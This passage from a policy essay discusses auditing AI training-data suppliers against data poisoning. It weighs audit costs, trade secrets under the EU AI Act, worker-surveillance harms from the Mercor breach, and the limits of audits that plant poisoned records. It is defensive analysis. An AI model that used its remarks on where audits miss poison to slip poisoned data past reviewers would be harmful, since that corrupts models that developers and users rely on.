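Checking one dataset seems affordable. Reviewing 6,000 records at $2 each would cost $12,000, or 2.4% of the price of a $500,000 dataset. Costs would rise quickly if 20 customers each inspected the same supplier separately, and a small labelling firm might leave the market. One shared audit would be cheaper, but the auditor would still need to examine each customer's deliveries.

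Trade secrets raise a more serious objection, since a supplier's files can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model. Under Recital 88, suppliers should not have to compromise their secrets when they assist a provider. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify the most sensitive information and keep it confidential. Article 25(4) does not provide for this, but the companies could arrange it by contract. The auditor should preferably work on the supplier's own systems and take away only the results, because a central collection of preference datasets would be an obvious target for hackers like Lapsus$.

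Closer supervision can also harm workers. Mercor faces at least seven class actions over the breach, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The exposed information included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, and the plaintiffs also object to how Mercor monitored them. A supplier told to watch for saboteurs might collect even more. But duplicate labelling and per-worker statistics require only the labels and a stable pseudonym for each worker, so preventing poisoning does not justify recording workers' screens.

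An audit can also make a developer less careful. If the supplier has passed, the developer may stop checking deliveries, and a regulator may accept the certificate as evidence of a reasonable effort. An auditor chosen and paid by the supplier also has a reason to be lenient. Audits would be more useful if auditors published their measurements, for example that reviewers caught 40 of the 50 poisoned records the auditor had planted, instead of reporting only that the company passed. That figure would still apply only to the kinds of poison the auditor had thought to plant.
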